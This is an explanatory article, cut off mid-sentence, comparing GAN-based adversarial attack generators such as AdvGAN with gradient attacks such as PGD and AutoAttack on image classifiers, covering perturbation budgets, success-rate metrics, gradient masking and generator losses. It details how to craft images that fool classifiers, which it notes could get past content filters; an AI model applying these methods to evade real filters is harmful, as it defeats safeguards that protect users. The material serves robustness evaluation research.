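# Whether GAN-based attacks match gradient search: how to compare their success rates, and what the evidence shows

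## What is being compared: adversarial examples, gradient search and attack generators

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would still give the right one. The alteration is often too faint to notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives security as one reason to study adversarial examples, since an attacker might use them to get past a content filter. Another reason is that they show how a model behaves in the worst case, which tests on randomly chosen pictures rarely reveal.

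There are two main ways to make an adversarial example. A gradient search starts from a single picture, computes the gradient (the direction in which small pixel changes raise the classifier's error fastest), changes the picture slightly in that direction, and usually repeats the process. Each new picture needs its own search. An attack generator is a separate neural network that the attacker trains once, on many pictures, to produce the harmful changes directly, so it can then handle any new picture in a single pass. Papers usually call this a GAN-based attack, and its main attraction is speed. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, reported that their generator made 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, while an attack that optimised each image separately took more than three hours. It is harder to say whether generators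 succeed as often as gradient searches, partly because papers count success in different ways.

### The problem that both attacks try to solve

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Call the list x, the correct label y and the classifier f. The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how badly the classifier does on that picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 means a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 means a loss of 1.61. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to make the loss small. Attacking it means leaving the weights alone and adjusting the picture to make the loss large. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image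 Classification*, write the attack as a maximisation, which in its most common form reads

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x' \,:\, \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

The attacker looks for the picture x′ with the highest loss among all pictures within a distance ε of the original. This set of pictures is called a ball of radius ε. The subscript ∞ means that distance is the largest change to any one number in the list, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε, which is called the perturbation budget.

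If ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, a pixel value of 0.50 may change to anything between 0.469 and 0.531, which is up to eight steps in either direction on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. A value of 0.99 may fall to 0.959 but can rise only to 1.00, the maximum brightness. Each change has little effect alone, but a 32 by 32 colour image contains 3,072 values, and the attack works by choosing the changes to all of them together.

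The budget varies between tests, so a success rate means little unless the budget is known. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a standard benchmark for defended classifiers, allows 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). These limits come from earlier work, which set them low enough that the correct label should not change. Wang and colleagues allow 16/255 on ImageNet, four times the RobustBench limit, because they study attackers who have no access to the target model. Xiao and colleagues allow 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which is nearly a third of the range from black to white.

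Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the known gradient attacks all attempted this same maximisation. One of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. An attack generator attempts the same maximisation, but it has to produce a good answer for every picture with one set of weights. Neither method is guaranteed to find the true maximum. Croce and colleagues note that computing a classifier's exact robustness inside such a ball is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known.

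The loss is also only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is a wrong answer. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest thinly over nine others, the loss is 0.92 but the answer is still right. If it gives the correct label 0.45 and a single rival 0.50, the loss is lower, at 0.80, but the answer is wrong. Comparisons between attacks therefore count wrong answers.

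### Counting successes

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier returns the wrong label the attacker chose, for example "speed limit" for a stop sign. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the targeted goal strictly harder because changing an image in many directions, including random ones, can move it out of its class, but few directions lead to a given other class. Comparing one attack's targeted success rate with another's untargeted rate therefore cannot show which attack is better.

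The success rate is the share of attacked pictures on which the attack reaches its goal. Papers on defences tend to report the opposite quantity, robust accuracy. Strictly, this is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every change the budget allows. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The attack may have missed a change that would cause an error, and a stronger attack can only lower the figure.

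Converting between the two takes one extra number, the clean accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right with no attack at all. If the success rate counts only pictures that were right to begin with, then for an untargeted attack

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example in the documentation of the *RobustBench* software. A defended classifier correctly labelled 46 of 50 pictures, a clean accuracy of 92%. A gradient attack at 8/255 then changed the answer on 19 of those 46, a success rate of 41%. The classifier still labelled the other 27 correctly, so its robust accuracy was 27/50, or 54%. This equals the clean accuracy times the share of attacks that failed (0.92 × 0.59). Counting every wrong answer under attack would give 23 out of 50, or 46%, but that credits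 the attack with four mistakes the classifier had already made. Success rate can't be converted to robust accuracy this way for a targeted attack, because a picture pushed into a wrong class other than the target is a failure for the attack but still an error for the classifier.

Four pictures make little difference here, but on classifiers that get more pictures wrong without any attack, the effect can account for the entire success rate. Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on a network that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures. PGD, run on a different network and transferred to this one, had a success rate of 22.1%, but the network got 22.2% of the same pictures wrong with no attack, so PGD achieved nothing. The strongest attack generator in that test scored 26.0% on the same network, and the attack caused only about 3.8 points of that.

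The public RobustBench leaderboard lists clean and robust accuracy side by side, which makes the correction easy. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

| CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Wrong under attack | Success rate on pictures first right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest-ranked defence | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.3% | 21.3% |
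| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| Small network with a provable guarantee | 44.73% | 32.64% | 67.4% | 27.0% |

The attack overturned a much smaller share of correct answers for the small network in the last row than for the one above it. The small network's higher error rate under attack makes it look easier to fool, but it already misclassified more than half the pictures before they were altered.

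Papers differ in which of these figures they report. Carlini and colleagues observe that some require the original picture to be classified correctly and others do not, and they ask authors always to report clean accuracy. Some papers instead use a "fooling rate", the share of pictures on which the classifier's answer changes, whether or not the original answer was right. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, found that random noise within a budget of 10/255 had a fooling rate of 17 to 24% on three ImageNet classifiers, so a rate in that range is not evidence that an attack works better than noise. Xiao and colleagues give most of their results as success rates, but their abstract reports first place in a public attack contest "with 92.76% accuracy". That is the accuracy of the classifier under attack, which got about 7% of the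 attacked pictures wrong.

### What the attacker has to work with

With full access, also called white-box access, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients for any picture. With query access, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the classifier's answers, which may be a score for every label or just the top label. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no contact with the target and instead prepares adversarial pictures on a substitute model, a different classifier whose weights the attacker knows. These pictures often fool the target too, though less reliably than they fool the substitute.

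Attack generators don't fit neatly into these categories, because their access to the target can differ between training and use. Xiao and colleagues coined the term "semi-whitebox" for a generator that is trained using the target's gradients but then runs without any access to the target. The fair comparison for such a generator is a gradient search with full access, since both have used the same information. A search that had only a substitute model would be at a disadvantage, as would a generator trained on a substitute and compared with a search on the target itself.

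The label "black-box" similarly covers different kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues use it for both transfer and query attacks. In Xiao and colleagues' black-box experiments, the attacker repeatedly queries the target to build a close copy of it, then trains the generator on the copy. These queries give the attacker considerably more information about the target than a transfer attacker gets.

### What "GAN-based attack" covers

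GAN stands for generative adversarial network, a method of producing realistic pictures that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It trains two networks together. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator, D, takes a picture and estimates the probability that it is a real one and not the generator's work. Training adjusts D to tell the two apart and adjusts G to make D fail:

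$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

When training goes well, G learns to produce pictures that D can no longer distinguish from real ones. The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples. GANs had been in use for some years before they became a common tool for attacking classifiers.

AdvGAN, developed by Xiao and colleagues, keeps both the generator and the discriminator of a GAN. The generator takes a real picture instead of random numbers and outputs a change to add to it. The discriminator scores how real the altered picture looks, and a separate training signal from the classifier under attack rewards the generator for causing wrong labels.

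Other attacks have no network that judges whether an image is real, but still use the term "discriminator". Naseer and colleagues use it for an ordinary pretrained classifier with frozen weights. They note that, unlike the discriminator in a traditional GAN, this classifier outputs a probability for each label. Only the generator changes during training, and a clipping step keeps its output within ε of the original. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) uses the same arrangement and terminology. By the definition above, this is not a GAN, because no second network is trained against the generator. Zhao and colleagues also introduce their whole family of "generative modeling" attacks through GANs, then explain that a fixed classifier replaces the discriminator. The distinction matters less for comparing success rates than the name suggests, because AdvGAN and the frozen-classifier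 designs both produce an attack generator that is trained once and used in a single pass.

Other attacks start from a GAN already trained to generate images. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a GAN that generates pictures of a requested class, and searches its random inputs for one whose picture people would assign to that class but the classifier would not. Because there is no original picture, there is no ε, and human judges have to confirm that each result shows the requested class. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) applies the same idea to StyleGAN2, a GAN known for its realistic output, and to an attacker who can only query the classifier. Both methods run a new search for every adversarial picture, so they are closer in method to gradient search than to AdvGAN,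 even though they also use a GAN. Their success rates measure how often the search finds such a picture, rather than how often a change within ε fools the classifier.

Privacy researchers also use the phrase "GAN-based attack" for attacks that reconstruct a model's private training data with a GAN. Those attacks are irrelevant to this comparison.

### The question, stated precisely

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that a claim about a defence state the accuracy, the budget and the attacker's access together, and gives the example of "90% accuracy" at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. A claim comparing two attacks should be equally specific. Both attacks should target the same classifier, with the same budget, goal (targeted or untargeted) and level of access. They should also use the same pictures, all of which the classifier labels correctly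 and none of which were used to train the generator. The gradient search and the generator are each tested on every picture, and the gap is the difference between their success rates.

Suppose both attacks are run on 1,000 such pictures with an untargeted goal. The search succeeds on 620 and the generator on 540, a gap of eight percentage points. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks picture by picture as well as on average. If both attacks succeed on the same 500 pictures, the generator alone succeeds on another 40. Each of those 40 has an adversarial example inside the ball that the search failed to find. Together the attacks succeed on 660 pictures, so at most 340 are safe. A generator can also match the search, or appear to beat it, simply because somebody ran the search badly.

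## Running the gradient search that serves as the baseline

Whether a generator outperforms PGD can depend on the settings PGD is run with. For example, a generator that succeeds on 54% of pictures does worse than a PGD search that reaches 62% but better than one that reaches 45%. To judge the comparison, a reader needs to know which settings make the search strong and how a classifier can make the search fail without being robust.

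### One step or many

The simplest gradient search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the whole budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss rose in a straight line all the way to the edge of the ball. That is often close enough to the truth for an undefended network, and one network in the 2014 experiments misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures. When the loss curves, the direction that was best at the start can be wrong further out. PGD allows for this by taking shorter steps and computing a new gradient after each one:

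$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the ball. The projection resets any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. The search starts from the original picture or a random point in the ball.

A toy classifier with two pixels and two labels shows the difference. Both pixels start at 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.07. Call the changes to the two pixels u and v, and let the wrong label lead the right one by

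$$\text{lead} = -0.28 + 3u + 0.6v - 10v^2$$

The answer becomes wrong when the lead rises above zero. The cross-entropy loss rises with the lead, so the attack can follow the lead's gradient, which is (3, 0.6 − 20v). Both parts are positive at the original picture, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.10, which leaves the lead just below zero. PGD first raises both by 0.07. There, the second part of the gradient is 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8, so the next step raises the first pixel again but lowers the second. This takes the first pixel to 0.64, outside the ball, and projection returns it to 0.60.

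| | Pixels | Lead of the wrong label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.280 | right |
| FGSM | 0.60, 0.60 | −0.020 | right |
| PGD after one step | 0.57, 0.57 | −0.077 | right |
| PGD after two steps | 0.60, 0.50 | +0.020 | wrong |

The lead peaks at 0.029, when the second pixel is 0.53. PGD never reaches that value with this step size because the second pixel keeps jumping between 0.50 and 0.57. If the constant in the formula were −0.305 instead of −0.28, PGD would fail however long it ran, even though an adversarial example would still exist.

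### Steps and restarts

Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of extra search effort on their adversarially trained MNIST network, which they later offered as a public attack challenge. The perturbation budget was 0.3, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 98.8%. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
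|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | 7.1% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | 9.6% |

A generator with a 6% success rate on this network would do better than the second attack in the table but clearly worse than the last. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

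Additional restarts bring diminishing returns. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at widely separated places, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better solutions. Restarts can still raise the success rate, because a tiny difference in loss decides whether the attack succeeds on a picture near the boundary between two labels.

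*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack contest that drew more than 1,600 teams and allowed an average of 100 gradient computations per picture. The third-placed team estimated that about half of the pictures were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the ranking depended on the remaining 10% or so. The six best attacks finished within 0.22 percentage points of one another, with error rates of about 51%. The contest therefore also shows that well-run searches reach similar success rates, at least on adversarially trained networks, the only kind it included.

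### The loss that the search follows

A network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit and written z, before it converts the scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss adds up how fast each wrong label's logit gains on the correct one, weighted by the probability of that wrong label:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

If the network gives the correct label a probability of almost 1, every weight in this sum is almost 0. The computer may then round the whole gradient to exactly 0, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a defence's logits by a large number can cause this without making the defence more robust, because it raises the network's confidence but leaves the predicted labels unchanged.

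The Carlini-Wagner loss, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids the problem of vanishing weights by comparing the logits directly. For an untargeted attack it is

$$L_{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

which is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. The original attack used a targeted version of this loss and no fixed budget. It looked for the smallest change δ that would produce a chosen label t, by minimising

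$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\ 0\right)$$

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the classifier relative to staying close to the original. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, though with larger changes, so the method searches for the smallest c that works. Other researchers, including Mądry and colleagues, used the attack's loss in PGD with a fixed ε. Both versions are called "C&W". A 100% success rate for the original version is of little use for judging a generator limited to 8/255, unless the paper also reports how many of the changes stayed within 8/255.

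### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) aims to spare the person running the test these choices. It introduces Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the first three checkpoints come after 22, 41 and 57 steps. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. In the two-pixel example, halving the step would let the second pixel settle closer to 0.53.

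They also introduced a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$L_{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR loss divides the Carlini-Wagner loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 8, 6 and 2, with the correct label first, the Carlini-Wagner loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. If a defence multiplies the logits by 100, the Carlini-Wagner loss becomes −200 and the DLR loss doesn't change.

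AutoAttack combines four attacks, none of which needs tuning:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.
- Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches, keeps the changes that help, and uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

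AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of its four attacks fools the network. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 defended networks without random components and compared the robust accuracy they measured with the figures claimed in the original papers. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of the networks. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8, and the robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was within 0.03 points of the one from a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

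Most reductions on networks with ordinary adversarial training were far smaller, around 2 to 5 points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. A carelessly run search may therefore understate the attack's success rate by a few points on a sound defence and by dozens on an unsound one. The choice of loss alone can make a difference that large. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss but 0% with the DLR loss.

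RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The top CIFAR-10 defence on its leaderboard has 73.71% accuracy under attack, compared with 59.53% for the strongest network that Croce and Hein tested at the same budget in 2020, so both kinds of attack now face much harder targets. The leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence for which Croce and colleagues considered a standard test unreliable: classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation each time they label a picture. It also accepts results from outside attacks that beat AutoAttack. Its creators added a warning for cases where Square Attack does much better than the gradient-based attacks. One such network had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one cut that to 7.40%.

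### The same attack in different software

A strong algorithm can still give a weak baseline, because software libraries implement the same attack differently. Cinà, Rony and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks in *AttackBench*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They allowed each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the classifier per picture. For each attack, they measured how accuracy fell as the budget ε grew, then compared that curve with the best one obtainable by pooling all the attacks. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the pool on every picture.

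On CIFAR-10, with ε limiting the largest pixel change, the best versions of Auto-PGD scored about 97.5%, ordinary PGD 93.2% and FGSM 62.9%. The version of Auto-PGD in the library ART scored only 77.5%. The gap between versions was wider with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes. Auto-PGD then scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in ART, which by default started from five random points instead of one. The gap was also wider on ImageNet with the largest change limited, where the original code scored 39.1% using the cross-entropy loss and the version in the library AdvLib scored 97% using the DLR loss.

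The benchmark had each attack search for the smallest budget at which it worked, so these scores are not success rates at a single ε. The extra restarts in ART used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. That version would probably look much better with one fixed ε and more computing time. The results still show that "we used Auto-PGD" is an incomplete description. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. None of their top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

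### When the gradients mislead

Even a well-implemented search can fail because of gradient masking, where following the gradients doesn't lead to the harmful inputs that exist inside the ball. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways defences cause it. Some include an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes from one computation to the next. A third kind repeatedly feeds the output of one network evaluation into another, which makes the gradient shrink towards zero or grow out of control. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found masking in 7 of 9 defences from a single 2018 conference.

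The usual checks rely on what should happen when gradients are informative:

- Many steps should do better than one.
- An attack with full access should do better than a transfer or query attack.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget should bring more successes, and a very large one should defeat the classifier completely. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same grey.

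According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), it is a strong indication of gradient masking if attacks without access to the gradients succeed and attacks with full access fail. Failing one check is stronger evidence of masking than passing all of them is evidence against it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the common five-point checklist misses some cases, particularly among defences that inject random noise.

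The checks also need equal perturbation budgets. A table in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) shows one CIFAR-10 network with 50.72% accuracy under FGSM and 94.24% under ten steps of PGD, both at "8/255". The limit applied to each pixel value for FGSM but to the sum of all the changes for PGD, so the gap is not evidence of severe masking.

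### A masked classifier from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) reports a new way of training classifiers to resist PGD. During training, the classifier picks a label, partly at random, and receives a reward if the label is correct. The table shows the accuracy of two six-layer CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one trained this way and the other with ordinary training. "Euclidean" budgets limit the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes.

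| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| PGD, Euclidean budget 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, largest change 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| AutoAttack, last figure reported | 11.60% | 11.96% |
| PGD on the ordinary network, Euclidean budget 7.0 | 5.81% | 8.29% |

Zou and colleagues investigated why PGD performed poorly in the second and third rows. On the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the other network it was about −0.2, so steps partly cancelled out, and the gradients were also much smaller.

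They did try attacks that don't use the target's gradients, and these removed the advantage. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%, far below its accuracy under PGD with full access. They also ran Square Attack as the last part of AutoAttack. How much it contributed is unclear, because the AutoAttack columns look like running totals: FAB's figure equals the preceding attack's in every row. But the advantage had already almost vanished under the first component, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which left the two networks with accuracies of 15.42% and 16.71%.

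The table's figures show that the Euclidean search missed many successful attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of at most √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. Every such change therefore fits within a Euclidean budget of 2.0, so the reinforcement-learning network's true robust accuracy at that budget can't exceed 15.76%. PGD gave 69.05%. A generator that fooled half the pictures at the same budget would have appeared to beat gradient search easily.

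Zou and colleagues accept that this training hides adversarial examples without removing them. They recommend combining it with adversarial training, and the combined network kept an advantage in the last AutoAttack column, scoring 32.41% against 19.55% for ordinary adversarial training. However, masking and real robustness can occur together. The combined network scored 48.63% against PGD with full access, but 30.88% against pictures transferred from the ordinary network.

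### Would a generator do better?

Zou and colleagues did not test an attack generator. One trained directly on a masked classifier would depend on the same gradients as PGD. If w stands for the generator's weights and x′ for the picture it produces, the chain rule gives the training signal as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial x'}{\partial w}$$

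The first factor is the gradient that PGD follows. If it is zero, the generator gets no training signal from the classifier. If it is erratic but not zero, the generator may have some advantage, because training averages over thousands of images and some of the error may cancel out. This is a plausible guess, but no experiment here supports it.

The transfer result suggests that it would be more promising to train the generator on an ordinary copy of the network and then apply it to the masked one. Such a generator could well beat PGD run on the masked network itself, but the advantage would come from using the copy, since PGD on the copy also succeeds. A fair comparison would use the same copy for both attacks.

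### The minimum baseline

For an untargeted attack with full access to the model, a comparison should include the complete AutoAttack. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, and it doesn't require the experimenter to choose a step size. A separate PGD run helps to explain any gap in success rates. It should take at least 100 steps from several random starting points, once with cross-entropy and once with the Carlini-Wagner or DLR loss, and the paper should report the step size and software version. FGSM, or PGD with ten steps from one starting point, is too weak to be the only baseline.

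The experimenter should also repeat the search at larger budgets and try at least one transfer attack. If the generator or the transfer attack beats the search by a wide margin, the experimenter should first suspect gradient masking or a faulty search. For a classifier with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step.

Some generators need a baseline other than AutoAttack. AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, so a targeted generator should be compared with a PGD search aimed at the same label. A generator trained without access to the target model should be compared with gradient attacks designed to transfer between models, and one tested against a purification defence should be compared with a gradient search adapted to that defence.

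## Training an attack generator

Training choices affect an attack generator's success rate, much as step size and restarts affect PGD's. The most important choice is the training loss. AdvGAN, the 2018 attack by Xiao and colleagues, uses the sum of three losses, and later designs mostly remove or replace some of them.

### AdvGAN's networks and losses

AdvGAN's generator, G, produces a change G(x) for a picture x. The altered picture, x + G(x), then goes to both the discriminator D and the target classifier f. Xiao and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks, with t as the chosen label. Training adjusts G to lower

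$$L = L_{adv} + \alpha L_{GAN} + \beta L_{hinge}$$

where each term is an average over the training pictures.

The fooling term, L_adv, measures how far the classifier is from returning t. The experiments used the targeted Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the logit of t with the highest of the other logits. An image adds nothing to this loss once t has the highest logit, so training then concentrates on the images that do not yet fool the classifier. The drawback is that an image can remain just across the decision boundary, where a slightly smaller perturbation may restore the correct label.

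The realism term is the GAN contest applied to altered pictures, with D trained to raise it and G to lower it:

$$L_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log(1 - D(x + G(x)))$$

The realism term is lowest when the generator G leaves the images unchanged. The discriminator D then receives identical real and generated images, so its best output is always 1/2, and the term equals 2 log(1/2), or about −1.39. G can't push the term below that against a well-trained D. If α, the weight on this term, is too large, the changes shrink towards zero and the success rate falls. If α is too small, D has almost no influence and G may produce conspicuous patterns.

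The size term penalises a change only when its Euclidean length exceeds a limit c:

$$L_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$$

This is a soft limit, because the generator can exceed it but incurs a penalty in the loss. Suppose that, ignoring the realism term, lengthening a change by one unit lowers the fooling term by 2. With β = 1, the total loss falls by 1, so training lengthens the change even beyond c. With β = 5, the total rises by 3, so training brings the change back to c. Below c the penalty is zero, however large β is, but the attack will fail if c is too small. Xiao and colleagues do not report how the success rate varies with α and β.

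The size term also measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, while the perturbation budget in their tests limited the change to each pixel, to 0.3 on MNIST. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST picture by 0.3 stays within that budget and gives a length of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. A change with a length of only 3 can exceed the budget, since it could alter nine pixels by 1.0 each. No useful value of c can therefore guarantee that a change stays within ε. Clipping the output before testing would enforce the limit, but the loss above does not account for what clipping removes.

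### Alternating training, and use without the target

AdvGAN's training repeats three steps on batches of 128 pictures:

1. The generator produces a change for every picture in the batch.
2. An update to D's weights makes it better at separating the originals from the altered pictures.
3. With D held fixed, an update to G's weights lowers the total loss L.

The classifier's weights never change, and it only supplies gradients to the generator.

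Training can stall if the discriminator, D, becomes too accurate. When D gives every altered picture a probability close to 0 of being real, the gradient of log(1 − D) almost vanishes, so the realism term has little effect on the generator's updates. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared differences between D's output and the correct answer, because earlier work had found that this made training more stable.

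Once the generator G is trained, the attacker can produce adversarial examples without access to the classifier. But if the owner later retrains the classifier, G would keep producing changes suited to the old weights, while a gradient search with full access would use the new gradients.

### What the discriminator contributes

Xiao and colleagues tested two simpler losses on MNIST and limited every attack to a maximum change of 0.3. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

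| Training loss | Success rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGAN loss | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| No discriminator: fooling term and soft size limit | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| No discriminator: fooling term and plain size penalty, ‖G(x)‖₂ | 86.2% | 13.8% |

Removing the discriminator multiplied the failures by five. This is surprising because the realism term competes with the fooling term and should, if anything, lower the success rate. The discriminator may discourage large isolated changes, so that the limit of 0.3 removes less of the attack, or it may steer training away from poor solutions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

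It may also exaggerate the discriminator's value. The paper presents the two simpler losses without adjustable weights, and a better balance between fooling the target model and keeping the changes small might have recovered some of the lost success. This matters most for the plain penalty, which pushes every change towards zero even when it is already well inside the limit. The paper gives one figure for each loss, on one easy dataset, and does not report how much the figures vary between training runs.

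Other results suggest that the benefit isn't general. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* that adding a discriminator's loss to the fooling loss "led to sub-optimal results". They were training a generator to produce a universal perturbation, a single change that fools the classifier on most pictures, so their finding doesn't directly contradict AdvGAN's. But high success doesn't require a real-or-fake discriminator. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, a generator trained without a discriminator had a fooling rate of 99.8% on the ImageNet classifier VGG-19, at a budget of 10/255.

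The discriminator was originally meant to make the altered images look realistic, and the evidence that it does so is also incomplete. Xiao and colleagues showed online workers 100 ImageNet pictures beside their AdvGAN versions. In 500 choices, the workers picked the AdvGAN version as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. However, the largest change to a pixel was 0.01, less than three steps on the 256-level scale, which would be hard to see whatever attack produced it. The workers saw no images from other attacks or from an AdvGAN generator trained without the discriminator.

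### A frozen classifier and a hard limit

Most later generators train against a frozen classifier alone, without AdvGAN's discriminator or size term. A fixed operation keeps the output within the budget.

GAP, the attack by Poursaeed and colleagues, keeps its changes within the limit ε by scaling them. If the largest change exceeds ε, GAP multiplies every change by the same factor to bring the largest down to ε. Clipping, now the usual method, reduces only the changes that exceed ε. Suppose the generator outputs changes of 40, 10 and −5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and ε is 10. Scaling gives 10, 2.5 and −1.25, while clipping gives 10, 10 and −5. Clipping therefore uses much more of the allowed change when a few values are very large.

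CDA, the attack in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, has a generator that outputs a whole picture, which may differ from the original by any amount. The altered picture is

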